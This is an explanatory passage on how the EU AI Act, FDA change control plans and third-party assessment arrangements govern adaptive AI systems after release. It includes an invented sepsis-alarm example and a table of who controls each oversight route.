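The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, usually its developer, to monitor the system after release. Under Article 72, the provider must write a monitoring plan. It must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and risk management. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and violations of fundamental rights. National authorities can order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it.

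The EU AI Act mentions feedback effects directly. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Under Article 43, such a system can keep changing without a new conformity assessment, the check it must pass before release, if the provider described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

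Only some deployed reinforcement learning systems would count as high-risk. A tutoring system probably would if a school used it to evaluate pupils' learning and choose what they study next. A dispatch system would if it assigned work based on a driver's individual behaviour, but perhaps not if it used only place and time, as Lyft's mostly does. An exercise app usually would not count unless it was a medical device that needed outside certification.

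Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Under that agreement, the monitoring duty for high-risk systems is not yet in force in December 2026.

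Separate duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health and society as a whole, and must report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026.

### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeated reviews would be impractical for software that retrains every month. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission.

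The FDA's guidance asks for three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a sepsis alarm, the plan might look like this:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain every three months on recent patients from the hospitals that use the alarm |
| Protocol | Test on 2,000 patients not used in training. Release only if the alarm catches at least 90 percent of sepsis cases and false alarms don't increase |
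| Impact assessment | Retraining may make the alarm more accurate for new patients but less accurate for rare conditions, so test these separately |

Manufacturers don't have to submit such a plan, and a change outside it may need a new review. A plan can also cover updates that software makes automatically, but a policy that changes nightly for each patient would be hard to test this way.

The alarm could pass every test in this plan without helping patients. If nurses got so used to false alarms that they ignored the alarm, the software would still detect 90 percent of cases, but treatment would begin no earlier. The three-monthly test uses recorded patient data, so it can't detect this change in nurses' behaviour.

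Other FDA rules do cover some outcomes. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to. The agency can also order recalls and, for certain devices, further studies after release. But it generally doesn't apply its device rules to low-risk wellness products, so they usually wouldn't cover an app that only encourages people to walk.

### Who controls each route

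None of these duties routinely requires a developer to show, after release, that people are better off with the system than without it. The AI Act's monitoring rules and the FDA's change plans mostly concern performance, and separate rules cover the reporting of serious harm. The Digital Services Act comes closer because it requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on people's well-being, but it does not require a comparison group.

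| Route | Who chooses the question | Who holds the data | Who can publish | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Report | Developer, using the template | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Election studies | Academics and Meta | Meta | Academic lead authors had the final say | Meta |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers, with a regulator's approval | Platform | Researchers, who must publish | The Commission, if the platform breaks the law |
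| METR at Anthropic | METR, for its risk assessments | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Assessors, within an agreed scope | OpenAI | Assessors, subject to redactions and other limits | OpenAI, including its board |
| AI Act monitoring | Provider, within the Act's requirements | Provider | Provider, with no general duty to publish the results | National authorities |
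| FDA change plan | Manufacturer, with the FDA's approval | Manufacturer | Manufacturer; the FDA publishes summaries and incident reports | FDA |

Buyers can use contracts to require some of what the law does not. A group of clinics buying an exercise app could require a dated changelog, notice before any change to the reward, a permanent holdout group and the right to publish the results. A single clinic may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, but a national health service that buys for millions of patients could insist on them.
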